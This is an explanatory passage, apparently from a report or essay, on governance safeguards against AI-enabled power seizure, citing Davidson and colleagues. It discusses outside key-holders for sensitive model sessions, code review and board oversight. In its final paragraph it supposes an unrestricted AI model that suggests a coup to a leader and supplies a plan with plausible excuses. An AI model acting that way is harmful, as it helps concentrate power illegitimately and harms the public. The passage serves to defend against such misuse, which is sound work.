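Davidson and colleagues suggest spreading control more widely inside companies by giving separate teams different stages of development, having several people review all the code, and appointing a strong, independent board. For a government-run project, they suggest that the legislature might approve top appointments and some of the most important decisions.

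An outside holder can refuse without losing a job, and can tell a court, a regulator or the press about a suspicious request. The company's head can't remove that holder by reorganising a department. But outsiders know less about the company's work, and may accept its explanation of a strange request because they can't judge it. An engineer at the company might know at once that it has no reason to study an army's radios. A group that includes both outsiders and employees could require an outsider's signature for every sensitive session and give employees a protected way to warn the holders.

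A determined leader might still get around such a rule. Davidson and colleagues reply that many leaders who would seize power are opportunists who would not go to that trouble. In their example, a leader first considers a coup because an unrestricted model suggests that it would serve the leader's aims. The model then provides a plan with plausible excuses. A leader who needs an outsider's signature to use that model may never have the conversation.
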